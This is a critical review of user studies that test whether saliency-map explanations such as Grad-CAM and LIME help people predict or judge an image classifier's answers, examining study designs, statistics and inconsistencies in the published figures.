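Predicting a classifier's output is more demanding than judging whether the classifier is right. Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022), in *Responsibility*, gave this task to 300 people and found nearly the same accuracy with Grad-CAM as with LIME. Kares and colleagues cite the study for these "similar accuracy levels". But every participant saw two kinds of explanation side by side, so no score measures the effect of one method alone.

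### How the prediction task worked

Khadivpour and colleagues trained VGG-16 to classify photos as birds, cats, dogs, aircraft or cars. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and had no special knowledge of AI. The researchers randomly assigned each participant two of six explanation types and introduced both in a short tutorial.

Each person then studied five photos with both explanations, the true class and the classifier's answer. Next, they saw five new photos with both explanations but without the classifier's answer, and chose which of the five classes VGG-16 had given. Participants received $3 plus 20 cents for each correct prediction. At the end, they said which of their two explanation types they preferred and which was easier to understand.

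Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP (another method that credits parts of the photo) were three of the six types. The other three show the participant an image from the classifier's training data. Responsibility, the researchers' own method, looks for the training image that did most to change the network weight that is most active for the new photo. Influence functions estimate which training images affected the answer most. The nearest-neighbour method searches the class that the classifier chose and shows the training image whose pixels are most similar to the photo's. Khadivpour and colleagues included it as a baseline that reveals the answer without reflecting anything else the network learned.

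The design has several strengths. Each participant had a different set of ten photos, so the results don't depend on a handful of images. VGG-16 had misclassified five of each person's photos, and the researchers spread these at random across the study and test phases.

### What the scores were

| | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all pairs that include the method | 54.8% | 56.2% |
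| Correct predictions, people who preferred the method | 47.5% | 50.0% |
| Times chosen as more understandable | 59 | 50 |
| Times preferred | 59 | 45 |

Khadivpour and colleagues report no significant difference between Grad-CAM and LIME on any of these measures. Users predicted significantly more accurately with pairs that included Responsibility (62.6%) or the nearest neighbour (64.8%) than with pairs that included influence functions (50.2%). No other differences in accuracy were significant.

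Participants found Responsibility significantly more understandable than LIME, and LIME significantly more understandable than SHAP. The paper gives no test result for Grad-CAM against LIME. None of the differences in preference were significant, although the researchers call Grad-CAM "the clear winner" on preference. Kares and colleagues later wrote that participants in this study preferred Grad-CAM to LIME and found it more understandable. The raw counts favor Grad-CAM on both measures. If 100 people saw each method, the gaps are 14 and 9 points, and a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 15 points for each.

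The counts also come mostly from comparisons with other explanations. Grad-CAM's 59 votes include those it won against SHAP and the three kinds of training image. Only 20 people chose directly between Grad-CAM and LIME, and the paper doesn't report how they voted.

### Naming the object scores 50%

A participant who ignores both explanations and names the animal or vehicle in the photo will predict the classifier's answer correctly only when the classifier was right. VGG-16 had misclassified half the photos, so this participant would score 50% on average. Khadivpour and colleagues describe scores near 50% as "around the level of chance", but random guessing among five classes would score only 20%.

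Scores for the pairs with Grad-CAM and LIME were about 5 and 6 points above this benchmark, respectively, while people who preferred either method scored at or slightly below it. Participants may have achieved these results without using the maps at all.

They don't prove that, however. Someone who predicted 70% of the classifier's correct answers and 30% of its mistakes would also score 50%, and predicting those mistakes would take some insight (or luck). Separate scores for the photos the classifier got right and those it got wrong would distinguish this person from someone who only names objects, but Khadivpour and colleagues report only the total.

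The maps will probably be of little use here, because a saliency map marks where the evidence for an answer lies but doesn't name the answer. If VGG-16 mistakes a cat for a dog, Grad-CAM and LIME may both mark the cat's head, as they might if the answer were "cat". Even a participant who used the maps to spot every mistake, and then picked one of the other four classes at random, would average only 62.5%.

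The 50% figure is also calculated rather than measured, so it may understate how well people predict without explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested LIME and four other explanation types on classifiers of text and tables, and had people predict the classifiers' answers before and after seeing explanations. They balanced the examples so that always giving the true label would score 50%. Before seeing any explanation, participants scored about 63% on text and 71% on tables, presumably because they had learned from examples of the classifier's answers.

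Khadivpour and colleagues' participants also studied five examples with answers. A participant might have noticed without looking at a map that, for example, the classifier tended to label dark cats as dogs. No group studied the same examples without explanations, so nobody can attribute the last 5 or 6 points to Grad-CAM, LIME or any other explanation.

### What the second explanation does to the comparison

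Six explanation types form 15 pairs, and 20 people saw each pair. Grad-CAM appears in five of these pairs, so 100 people saw it. Of these, 20 also saw LIME, 20 saw SHAP and 60 saw a training image. The 100 people who saw LIME were split the same way, with 20 also seeing Grad-CAM, 20 SHAP and 60 a training image.

Participants could answer from the training images alone, without using the map. If the photo showed a cat and the nearest neighbour was a dog, a participant who had worked out how the method behaves would answer "dog". Copying the nearest neighbour's class every time would score 100%. Khadivpour and colleagues write that Responsibility and influence functions also revealed the class, although these methods select images for their effect on the network, and those images may not always belong to the predicted class.

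This could account for everything above 50%. If the 20 people who had Grad-CAM with a nearest neighbour scored 74%, and the other 80 scored 50% by just naming the object, the average for Grad-CAM would be the reported 54.8%. For LIME, the people who had a nearest neighbour would need to score 81%. The paper doesn't give scores for individual pairs of explanations, so these figures are only an illustration, but they are plausible for people who had the answer on the screen.

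The 20 people who saw both Grad-CAM and LIME provide no comparison of the two on accuracy, because their predictions count equally towards both averages and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. The gap of 1.4 points comes entirely from the other 80 viewers of each method, 60 of whom had a training image to look at.

A real difference between the methods could therefore almost disappear. Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone with a training image relied on it and ignored the map. A difference between Grad-CAM and LIME could then appear only among people whose second explanation was SHAP. Each pair makes up a fifth of its method's average, so if Grad-CAM users did 20 points better than LIME users in the SHAP pairs, the two averages would differ by just 4 points.

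A researcher also can't subtract the second explanation's contribution afterwards, because the effects of explanations don't simply add up. Hase and Bansal gave some participants a combination of LIME and three other explanation types. Their accuracy rose by 3.8 points on text and 0.3 on tables, with margins of error of 10 points or more. LIME alone had raised accuracy on tables by 11 points. The margins are too wide to be sure, but the combination may well have made useful information harder to pick out from less useful information. The same could have happened to people who saw Grad-CAM or LIME next to a puzzling training image.

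Khadivpour and colleagues tried to get around this problem by grouping participants according to the explanation they preferred, assuming they had relied on it. People who preferred Responsibility scored 83.6% and those who preferred the nearest neighbour scored 81.5%, compared with 47.5% for those who preferred Grad-CAM and 50.0% for those who preferred LIME.

But participants chose their favourite after the test. Those who had noticed that the training image reveals the answer would score well and probably prefer it, while those who missed this would do worse and be more likely to choose the map. The grouping may therefore separate people by whether they noticed this, and part of the gap would appear even if the maps were equally useful to both groups. The low scores are still the study's most direct evidence about people who relied on a map, and they show no evidence that either method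 helped.

### How other prediction tests avoid giving the answer away

Hase and Bansal had participants study explanations of one set of inputs and then predict the classifier's answers on another set without any explanations. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for testing explanations with people or language models, separates the two sets in the same way because an explanation at the test stage "would leak the label".

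An explanation can stay on the screen while participants predict the classifier's answer, as long as it doesn't reveal that answer. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated classifier would label wavy curves. The label depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch but looked the same in both cases, so participants had to use the heatmap and the curve together. Baer and colleagues chose curves because people can often do image tasks, such as identifying a cat, by intuition, without learning anything from the explanation.

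Given their results, it is not surprising that crowd workers with five study examples scored in the mid-50s in 2022. Even when the heatmap marked exactly the right stretch, people predicted only 69% of the labels correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Some reached high scores while others stayed near chance. The task had a single simple rule, and the explanations had none of the errors that Grad-CAM or LIME can make.

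### The sample size and the figures that don't add up

Kares and colleagues describe the experiment as having "a small sample size of 20 participants". The experiment had 300 participants, and 20 of them saw each pair. The researchers' worry about precision is still justified.

The 20 people in a pair made five predictions each, for a total of 100. With accuracy near 50%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}}=0.05$$

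The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or plus or minus 10 points, so a pair that scored 55% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 45% to 65%.

This calculation treats the 100 predictions as independent, but five predictions by one person tend to be right or wrong together. A participant who has discovered the nearest-neighbour trick will get all five right. Statisticians call this clustering and correct for it with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

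$$1+\rho\,(m-1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of predictions per person and $\rho$ measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values of $\rho$ in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20, the design effect for five predictions per person is 1.8, and the margin grows from 10 points to about 13. A $\rho$ of 0.20 is plausible for a prediction task, since the spread between people in Baer and colleagues' best group implies a value of about 0.22.

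Several of the published figures are inconsistent with the design:

- **Viewers per method.** The paper gives 75. But 300 people who each saw two of six types make 600 viewings, or 100 per type. The understandability votes fit this number, because they average 50 per type, which is half of 100, as they must when everyone picks one of two.
- **Predictions.** The paper gives 3,000 in total, "or 100 predictions for each XAI approach". Five predictions from each of 300 people make 1,500, and each type was on the screen for 500 of them. The total of 3,000 may count every prediction twice, once for each explanation shown.
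- **Preferences.** The votes add up to 297 rather than 300.
- **Accuracy by preference.** The 45 people who preferred LIME would have made 225 predictions. With 112 correct they would score 49.8%, and with 113 they would score 50.2%, so the reported 50.0% must come from a different number of people or an unexplained way of averaging.

The significance tests are also hard to follow. LIME's lead over SHAP in understandability (50 votes to 36) was significant, but Grad-CAM's larger lead (59 to 36) was not. This could happen if each test used only the 20 people who had compared the two methods directly, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

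Because of this, a reader cannot reconstruct the main accuracy figures, and differences of a point or two between methods deserve no weight. Nothing here suggests that the figures are wrong by a large amount.

### Why the null result is not evidence of equality

A non-significant difference means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, warns that many researchers forget this and treat such a result as proof that an effect is absent. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a better procedure, in which researchers decide in advance on the smallest difference that matters and then test whether the data rule out differences that large.

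Baer and colleagues did something similar with a limit of 10 points. When the share of the heatmap on the right stretch fell from 100% to 85%, accuracy fell by 6.6 points, with an interval from a 14.8-point loss to a 1.7-point gain. When the share fell from 70% to 55%, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, with an interval from a 7.0-point loss to a 3.2-point gain. Neither drop was significant, but only the second interval excludes a loss of 10 points. They therefore called the first comparison inconclusive and concluded that there was no meaningful difference in the second.

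In 2022, LIME's viewers scored 1.4 points higher than Grad-CAM's. With 100 viewers per method and the same allowance for clustering, the interval runs from about 6 points in Grad-CAM's favour to 9 points in LIME's. It easily includes the 3-point advantage for Grad-CAM that Kares and colleagues found when people judged single photos, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

The interval makes a 10-point gap between the two averages unlikely. But most of the people included in those averages also had a training image that could give them the answer, so the gap between people who see only Grad-CAM and people who see only LIME could be much larger.

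## Experiments that test Grad-CAM without LIME

Several of the best-known user studies tested Grad-CAM but not LIME. They can show when Grad-CAM helps people, but not whether it helps more than LIME, because nobody knows how LIME users would have done on the same images. Using a LIME score from another experiment doesn't solve this. In the largest of these studies, people who saw no maps averaged 60% on one set of images and 75% on another, so a 15-point gap between two experiments may have nothing to do with the explanations.

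### Learning to predict three classifiers

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) tested whether saliency maps teach people rules that they can apply to new images. The researchers recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk, of whom 723 passed a practice session, a quiz and several attention checks. For each of three sets of images, that left eight groups of about 30 people.

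Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They did this three times. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebo maps, which marked the eye-catching parts of each photo without using the classifier. The other six groups each saw explanations from a different method, one of which was Grad-CAM. The maps appeared only while participants were studying. Participants could look back at the five study images, so the task didn't depend on memory.

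Each set of images had two classes:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network, InceptionV1, relied on the background, such as snow or grass, as in LIME's original husky-wolf test.
- **Leaves.** The leaves came from two plant families that novices cannot tell apart by outline.
- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, often confuses the two.

For the huskies and the foxes, the researchers chose images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them and someone who simply named the animal would score 50%.

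Colin and colleagues measure the benefit of an explanation with a score they call Utility. After $K$ study images, it is

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied without maps}}$$

A value of 1 means the maps made no difference, and a value below 1 means people did worse with them. The overall Utility combines the three rounds. For Grad-CAM, the published values match the average accuracy with maps divided by the average accuracy without them.

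| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy without maps | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Average accuracy with placebo maps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Average accuracy with Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Grad-CAM's Utility | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Highest possible Utility | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful of the six methods for huskies and wolves, where its gain was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Its gain on leaves was not significant. On foxes, Grad-CAM users had the lowest average of the eight groups, but the differences between groups could be due to chance.

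The last row of the table follows from the formula, since nobody can score above 100%. People did fairly well on leaves without help, so even a perfect explanation could not have reached the Utility score of 1.34 that Grad-CAM achieved on huskies. Grad-CAM closed 54% of the gap to a perfect score on huskies and 30% on leaves. By this measure the two results still differ, but by less than their Utility scores do.

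Grad-CAM users also learned quickly. After only five husky and wolf photos, they predicted 77.6% of the answers correctly, more than people without maps managed after fifteen. On leaves, Grad-CAM users led by 12 points after the first round but by only 4 after the third, because the group without maps kept improving. The maps may have helped people find a rule sooner, but many of them might eventually have found it without maps.

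Colin and colleagues conclude from the placebo maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak, because the placebo group scored only 3 to 4 points below the group with no explanation on huskies and foxes, and slightly above it on leaves. The placebo maps are more useful for ruling out the idea that any colourful picture makes people pay more attention, since the Grad-CAM group scored 24 points higher than the placebo group on huskies.

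### Did Grad-CAM help with one classifier only?

A significant result for one classifier and a non-significant result for another do not show that Grad-CAM's effect differs between them. In the leaf results, for example, integrated gradients, another of the six methods, had a Utility of 1.11 and a significant gain (p = 0.03), while Grad-CAM had a Utility of 1.10 and its gain was not significant. These nearly equal scores are not good evidence that only one of the methods works on leaves.

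The right comparison is between the gains. Colin and colleagues don't report one, but their averages and test statistics allow a rough calculation, assuming 30 people per group:

| | Grad-CAM's gain over no maps | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | +21 points | +14 to +28 |
| Leaves | +7 points | +3 to +12 |
| Foxes | −6 points | −12 to −1 |

These intervals are not adjusted for the 28 possible comparisons among eight groups, which is why the interval for leaves can exclude zero even though the result failed the researchers' stricter test. Grad-CAM probably helped a little with leaves. The gain on huskies was about 13 points larger than the gain on leaves, with an interval of roughly 5 to 22, so the benefit seems to vary between the three settings.

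That still doesn't show that the classifier caused the difference, because the researchers changed the network, the images and the task all at once. InceptionV1 had learned a simple rule about the background, the leaf network had to detect fine botanical detail, and ResNet50 made mistakes on two animals that look alike. If ResNet50 had learned the same shortcut with snow, Grad-CAM might have helped just as much. To isolate the classifier's effect, researchers would have to show people the same images with several networks.

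### Where the classifier looks and what it sees there

Colin and colleagues suggest that saliency maps fail on the foxes because they mark where the evidence is but not what the network detects there. With the husky-wolf classifier, the location is nearly enough, because once people notice that the network relies on the ground behind the animal, they can see that the ground is white in some photos and green in others. But if a map marks a fox's ears, the network might be responding to their width, how pointed they are, or the colour of the fur.

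*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a photo of an astronaut on the moon that ResNet50 labelled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marks the important regions but doesn't explain the mistake. The paper's method, also called CRAFT, sorts the network's responses to many image crops into recurring patterns, or concepts, and shows where each one appears in the photo. The two most influential concepts here were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. The network had apparently mistaken part of the spacesuit for ski pants.

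To test the idea, Colin and colleagues cut out the patches that each method marked as most important and measured how similar the patches from the two classes looked. They used LPIPS, an automatic measure that tracks human judgements of similarity fairly well, and subtracted it from 1 so that a higher score means more similar patches. For Grad-CAM, the similarity was 0.24 for huskies and wolves, 0.31 for leaves and 0.38 for foxes. Grad-CAM was most useful for huskies and wolves, less useful for leaves and least useful for foxes. Across all the methods and image sets, the more alike the marked patches looked, the less the maps helped.

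This is suggestive, but the three sets of images also differed in many other ways. ResNet50's mistakes on foxes may follow no rule that a person could learn from fifteen examples, whatever the explanation. The researchers also propose that maps might stop helping beyond some level of similarity, but their own figures are evidence against a fixed limit. With integrated gradients, the leaf patches were more alike (0.41) than the fox patches (0.39), yet people gained significantly on leaves and not at all on foxes.

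Grad-CAM's coarse grid may also partly explain these results. The leaf network seemed to rely on veins or on the edge of the leaf, and Colin and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's blobs are too large to pick these out. The pattern was reversed for a plain gradient map, which gives every pixel its own value. It was one of the least useful methods for huskies (1.06) and tied for the most useful for leaves (1.13). Perhaps a map is more useful when its resolution suits the features the classifier uses, with large blobs for the background and finer maps for small details.

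The experiment with simulated curves by Baer and colleagues provides better evidence for the difference between "where" and "what". Participants in one group each saw forty curves with heatmaps that marked exactly the right stretch, and they saw the correct answer after twenty of them. When the researchers later asked what pattern the AI had used, only 14 of the 51 people in this group named the local peaks and valleys that decided the label. Another 31 named something else, such as the overall trend.

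### More faithful maps were not more useful

Maps could also fail because they are unfaithful. Colin and colleagues checked this with deletion and two other faithfulness metrics, but none of the metrics predicted which maps would help people. The fox maps were not noticeably less faithful than the rest, so poor faithfulness does not explain their failure. On huskies and leaves, some of the methods that scored best on faithfulness were the least useful.

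The researchers call this alarming for the field because developers routinely use such metrics to choose between methods. But the comparison cannot isolate faithfulness because, as Baer and colleagues point out, the methods' maps also differed in sharpness, complexity and general appearance, any of which could make a faithful map hard to read. A separate analysis by Colin and colleagues fits this objection. The visually simplest maps were the most useful on huskies, though the link was not clear on leaves.

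Faithfulness mattered a great deal when Baer and colleagues kept the look of the heatmap constant and changed only its position. Accuracy fell from 69% to 54% when only 70% of the heatmap lay on the right stretch, and nobody in that group scored above 75%. The metrics may therefore measure faithfulness poorly, or the differences between real methods may be too small for people to benefit from.

### Believing the classifier when it is wrong

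*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) examined whether explanations help people catch a classifier's mistakes, in a series of small Mechanical Turk studies with 50 people each. People using Grad-CAM saw either photos of birds, whose species the classifier had to name, or ImageNet photos. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to rely on the maps rather than their own knowledge.

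In one task, participants saw a photo with a single map and judged whether the classifier's prediction was right. In another, they saw four maps of the same photo, one for each possible class, and picked both the class they thought was correct and the class they thought the classifier had chosen. Guessing would score 25% on each question.

| | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the classifier when it was right | 72.4% | 70.8% |
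| Believed the classifier when it was wrong | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class when the classifier was right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Picked the correct class when the classifier was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Picked the classifier's answer when it was right | 69.2% | 48.0% |
| Picked the classifier's answer when it was wrong | 53.6% | 35.6% |

The bird users believed two-thirds of the wrong predictions, almost the same share as of the right ones. If the classifier had been right on half the photos, they would have judged its predictions correctly about 53% of the time, and the ImageNet users 58%. Labarta and colleagues' Grad-CAM users also accepted most wrong answers, about 58%.

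Kim and colleagues see this as confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. Their results don't quite show that the maps created that trust, because no group judged predictions without maps. With the class names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge. Participants also had to say whether a prediction was right without knowing what it was. Many may have assumed from the start that a computer is usually right, and a map over the middle of a bird gave them little reason to change their minds.

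The 71.2% and 26.4% figures measure different things, so the drop between them does not by itself show that people understood less. When the classifier is right, a person can find the correct class by picking the most convincing map, because the correct class is also the one the classifier chose. The same strategy leads to the classifier's mistake when it is wrong, and to find the correct class a person would have to reject the most convincing map and know something about birds.

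The last row better shows what people understood about the classifier itself. When the classifier was wrong, people still identified its answer for 53.6% of the birds, about twice the rate of guessing. The Grad-CAM maps therefore carried some information about what the classifier had chosen, though much less on ImageNet (35.6%). They carried almost no information about whether that choice was correct, so such maps could be of some use for predicting a classifier's answers but of very little use for catching its mistakes.

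Telling people the true class didn't help them pick correctly. When Kim and colleagues repeated the ImageNet study with the true class name shown, the share of correct picks fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2% when the classifier was right and from 30.0% to 27.2% when it was wrong. They suggest that people then looked for the map that best covered the named object, which isn't necessarily the map for the right class. With 50 people in each study, changes this small are weak evidence.

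### Heatmaps compared with similar photos

People who use a classifier normally see its answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed 320 lay users a photo with ResNet-34's answer and confidence, and asked them to accept or reject the answer. Some users saw nothing else. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, another kind of heatmap, or the three most similar training photos from the class that the network had predicted.

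The network misclassified two-thirds of the test images, half of them because the researchers had slightly altered the pixels to fool it. On ImageNet, users correctly judged 72.4% of the network's answers with the confidence score alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with similar photos. On a harder set of dog breeds, the figures were 61.7%, 60.6% and 57.2%, so neither kind of explanation helped there.

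The similar photos probably worked on ImageNet because they show what the class looks like. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, three photos of real lorikeets made the mistake easy to see, whereas a heatmap only marked the bird. With dogs, the network often confused two breeds that lay users couldn't tell apart either.

Grad-CAM looks better if one leaves out the altered images and weights the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, users then judged 84.8% of the answers correctly with the confidence score alone and 88.8% with the best heatmap. But one of the heatmaps came from a program that marks the most prominent object in a photo without using the classifier, and users who saw it also scored at least about 2 points higher than those with the confidence score alone. Part of the benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to the object, without telling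 people anything about the network.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers. The five with Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six with similar photos averaged 76.7%. We can't conclude much about experts in general from so few people, but the results don't suggest that Grad-CAM is much more useful to people who know how it works.

### Predicting what happens when part of the photo is hidden

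Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, gave 60 students a different kind of prediction task. Each question showed two copies of a photo with different parts covered, and the students chose the copy that the classifier would recognise more confidently. The Grad-CAM group averaged only 5.3 correct answers out of 10, where guessing would give 5, even though the task should suit a saliency map well, since covering an important region should lower the classifier's confidence more than covering an unimportant one. Students in this group were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

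The students who saw structured attention graphs, the researchers' own method, averaged 8.6. These graphs show several versions of the photo with only a few patches visible, and the classifier's confidence in each. The questions asked for nearly the same information, so the size of the gap is not a fair measure of how much more people understood.

The Grad-CAM result is still informative because it points to something a single heatmap leaves out. Shitole and colleagues found that a network can often recognise an object from any of several regions. If it can recognise a bird from either the head or the wing, covering the head makes little difference, but covering both stops it from recognising the bird. A heatmap may mark both regions in red, but a viewer can't tell from it whether the network needs both or just one.

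### Newer studies and newer networks

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to replicating the work by Colin and colleagues. It used the same test format with 465 participants, but with more study images in the later rounds, and it replaced the leaf photos, which were no longer available, with photos of otters and beavers. It didn't include a Grad-CAM group, so Grad-CAM's Utility of 1.34 on huskies is still based on about 30 people in one experiment.

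The abstract of *CRAFT* reports significant gains in two of the three original settings, which seemed to confirm that people need to know "what" the network sees and not only "where" it looks. When Geng and colleagues ran CRAFT again, its Utility was 0.89 for huskies, 1.00 for otters and beavers, and 0.92 for foxes, so it helped with none of them. This may be because they presented every method as boxes drawn on the photo, which could have removed much of what makes CRAFT different from a heatmap.

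The paper's own method, VisionLogic, reached 1.25 on huskies with the same kind of boxes. It uses Grad-CAM to propose regions for individual features in the network, then blurs each region and keeps it only if this switches the feature off. So an explanation that only marks regions can still help people discover a rule about the background, as Grad-CAM did in the original experiment.

No method beat the group without explanations on the foxes. This resembles the earlier failure, but the new study left little room for improvement. The group without explanations averaged 86%, compared with 60% in the old study, so even a perfect explanation could have raised the Utility only to 1.17. The classifier was probably right on most of the images, because if it had again been wrong on half of them, people would have needed a lot of insight to reach 86% unaided. If so, the new result is a poor test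 of whether explanations help people understand a classifier's failures.

Geng and colleagues also criticise earlier work for using statistical tests without checking their assumptions. When a task is easy, scores cluster near 100%, and the usual tests can give misleading results. Grad-CAM's 21-point gain on huskies is so large that a different test would be unlikely to overturn it. The leaf result was already close to the cut-off, so a different test could find it significant or not.

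Where the network is named, the Grad-CAM results above all come from CNNs. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information between them. No published user study seems to repeat the Colin or HIVE experiments with Grad-CAM on such a network. *Keypoint Counting Classifiers* (2025) used HIVE's question about whether a prediction is right in a user study of transformer-based classifiers, but it compared classifiers with built-in explanations and did not include Grad-CAM.

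A replication on a transformer would first have to define Grad-CAM, because transformers don't end in the usual kind of convolutional layer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published work, found that researchers use the name for several different calculations. Some average the gradients into one weight per channel, as in the original method, while others apply the gradients directly to the attention values. Some report using a "feature map" or an "attention map" without specifying which part of the network it came from. Two user studies of Grad-CAM on the same transformer could therefore get different results only because they showed people different explanations.

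## Games and recognition tests that reveal an image piece by piece

In *Eye into AI*, an online game by Morrison and colleagues, the same players used both Grad-CAM and LIME, which allows a direct comparison. Players named the object in a photo sooner with Grad-CAM. But a person can name an object from a few fragments without learning anything about the classifier, so the result mainly shows which method's fragments are easier to recognise. Other tests of this kind have the same weakness, and none of those described below includes LIME.

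### How the game works

Morrison and colleagues chose 39 photos that GoogLeNet, the CNN they used, classified correctly. Each showed one unmistakable object, such as a parrot or a train. The 50 players came from Prolific, and 70% of them did not consider themselves knowledgeable about AI.

Everyone played three games, one for each method. The third method, feature visualisation, generates artificial images that strongly activate parts of the network. Only 20% of players ever named the object from these images.

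Each game began with an explainer round. The player saw, in random order, the five fragments of a photo that the method ranked highest and the five it ranked lowest. She chose four as hints for a future player, with the most helpful first.

Two guesser rounds followed, one with the method's top fragments and one with a random version. A new fragment appeared every ten seconds, up to four. The player could type as many guesses as she liked and earned more points for needing fewer fragments. Players received $1.60, and the top half of scorers got another dollar.

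### Equal areas but different shapes

A method that reveals more of the photo has an unfair advantage, so Morrison and colleagues made each fragment cover about the same area. For Grad-CAM, they ranked the pixels by importance and revealed them a tenth at a time, starting with the most important. For LIME, they used superpixels that each covered about a tenth of the photo and revealed them in order of weight.

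The match is only approximate. The researchers mention getting seven or eight superpixels per photo. If these covered the whole photo, the average LIME fragment was about 13% of it, which would slightly favour LIME.

LIME also normally works with many more superpixels than this. With so few, a thousand randomly altered copies of the photo are plenty, so the rankings were probably more stable than usual, but LIME could not single out a small detail such as an eye or a beak.

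Fragments of equal size can reveal different amounts about an object. A Grad-CAM map fades smoothly from its peak, so the first fragment is usually a rounded patch, and later fragments tend to extend it outwards. The patch can cross object boundaries and may include a parrot's eye, its beak and some of the branch behind it. A LIME superpixel tends to stop at the edges that make an object recognisable, so a plain green one could be a wing or a leaf.

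### What the players recognised

Morrison and colleagues used a random choice of superpixels as the placebo for LIME. For Grad-CAM, they laid one photo's map over another photo, for example a bell pepper's map over a parrot. The totals for four fragments are sums of the shares in the paper's chart.

| | Grad-CAM | LIME | Placebo Grad-CAM | Placebo LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the object from the first fragment | 54% | 36% | 8% | 6% |
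| Named it within four fragments | 80% | 68% | 56% | 46% |
| Average number of guesses | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Both methods clearly beat their placebos on the first fragment, so both contain information about where the object is. Grad-CAM's lead over LIME was significant on that fragment (adjusted p = 0.03) but not across all four (adjusted p = 0.26).

The first of these p-values is probably too low. Morrison and colleagues used Dunn's test, which estimates random variation from all six conditions. Few players in the other four conditions recognised anything from the first fragment, so their results varied little, and this lowers the estimate used to compare Grad-CAM with LIME. A direct comparison of the two methods, with 27 players succeeding with Grad-CAM and 18 with LIME, gives a p-value of about 0.07. The 95% interval for the gap then runs from 1 percentage point in LIME's favour to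 37 in Grad-CAM's.

Both calculations also treat the observations as independent, although the same 50 people played every condition. Someone who is good at guessing from fragments will tend to do well with both methods. A paired test would remove that source of variation by comparing each player's results across the two methods, and might well give stronger evidence for Grad-CAM. But each player had only one scored round per method, and with 50 rounds per method spread over 39 photos, a few easy photos could have made a visible difference.

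After all four fragments, Grad-CAM still led by 12 points, with an interval from about 5 points in LIME's favour to 29 in Grad-CAM's, so the result doesn't show that LIME caught up. Among players who had not recognised the object from the first fragment, 13 of 23 recognised it after more Grad-CAM fragments and 16 of 32 after more LIME fragments. Differences also shrink because most objects are easy to recognise when 40% of the photo is visible. Even with a Grad-CAM map made for a different photo, 56% of players found the answer, and LIME was not significantly better than that (adjusted p = 0.25).

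The placebo results don't show whether Grad-CAM won because of the shape of its fragments. The placebos' scores on the first fragment were almost the same, but a piece of background is useless whatever its shape. A rounded patch could still show an object better than a superpixel does when both cover part of the object.

In the explainer round, 86% of the Grad-CAM fragments that players chose were among the method's top five, compared with 68.5% for LIME and 50% expected by chance. But players were choosing hints that would help someone name the object, so a method scores well here if it ranks the object above the background.

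### Naming the wolf without understanding the classifier

Suppose Morrison and colleagues had used the classifier that labels an image "wolf" whenever it contains snow. A photo of a wolf in snow would qualify for the game, because the classifier labels it correctly. With a faithful map, the game would reveal the snow first, and players would guess "polar bear" or "ski slope". With a map that always marked the animal's face, regardless of the classifier, players would guess "wolf" from the first fragment. Even revealing pieces at random would probably help players more than the faithful map, since some pieces would show part of the wolf.

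In the explainer round, players looking for good hints would choose the face, which a faithful method would rank near the bottom. The game would record this as disagreement between people and the method, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the method was less intuitive.

The snow is a bad hint only because the player doesn't know the classifier's answer. If she knew it was "wolf", the white patches would be the most useful hint on the screen. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes a similar problem with the basic pointing game, which only checks whether a map's brightest pixel falls on the object. The maps that fail this test may be the most insightful, because they can reveal that a classifier uses the background.

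GoogLeNet probably relied mainly on the object in most of the 39 photos. If so, a fragment that shows the object well is also fairly faithful to the model, and Grad-CAM's lead is some evidence that its maps are more faithful than LIME's. But the score can't confirm this, because when a player fails to recognise a LIME fragment, LIME may have marked the wrong region or correctly marked a region that means nothing to people. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises this as a general objection to evaluating saliency maps with people.

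More accurate networks could make the problem worse. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared the features that networks use to recognise photos with those that people consider important, and found a trade-off between a network's accuracy and its agreement with people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same trade-off on three datasets. When a network relies on different features than people do, a more faithful map could easily be harder for people to guess from.

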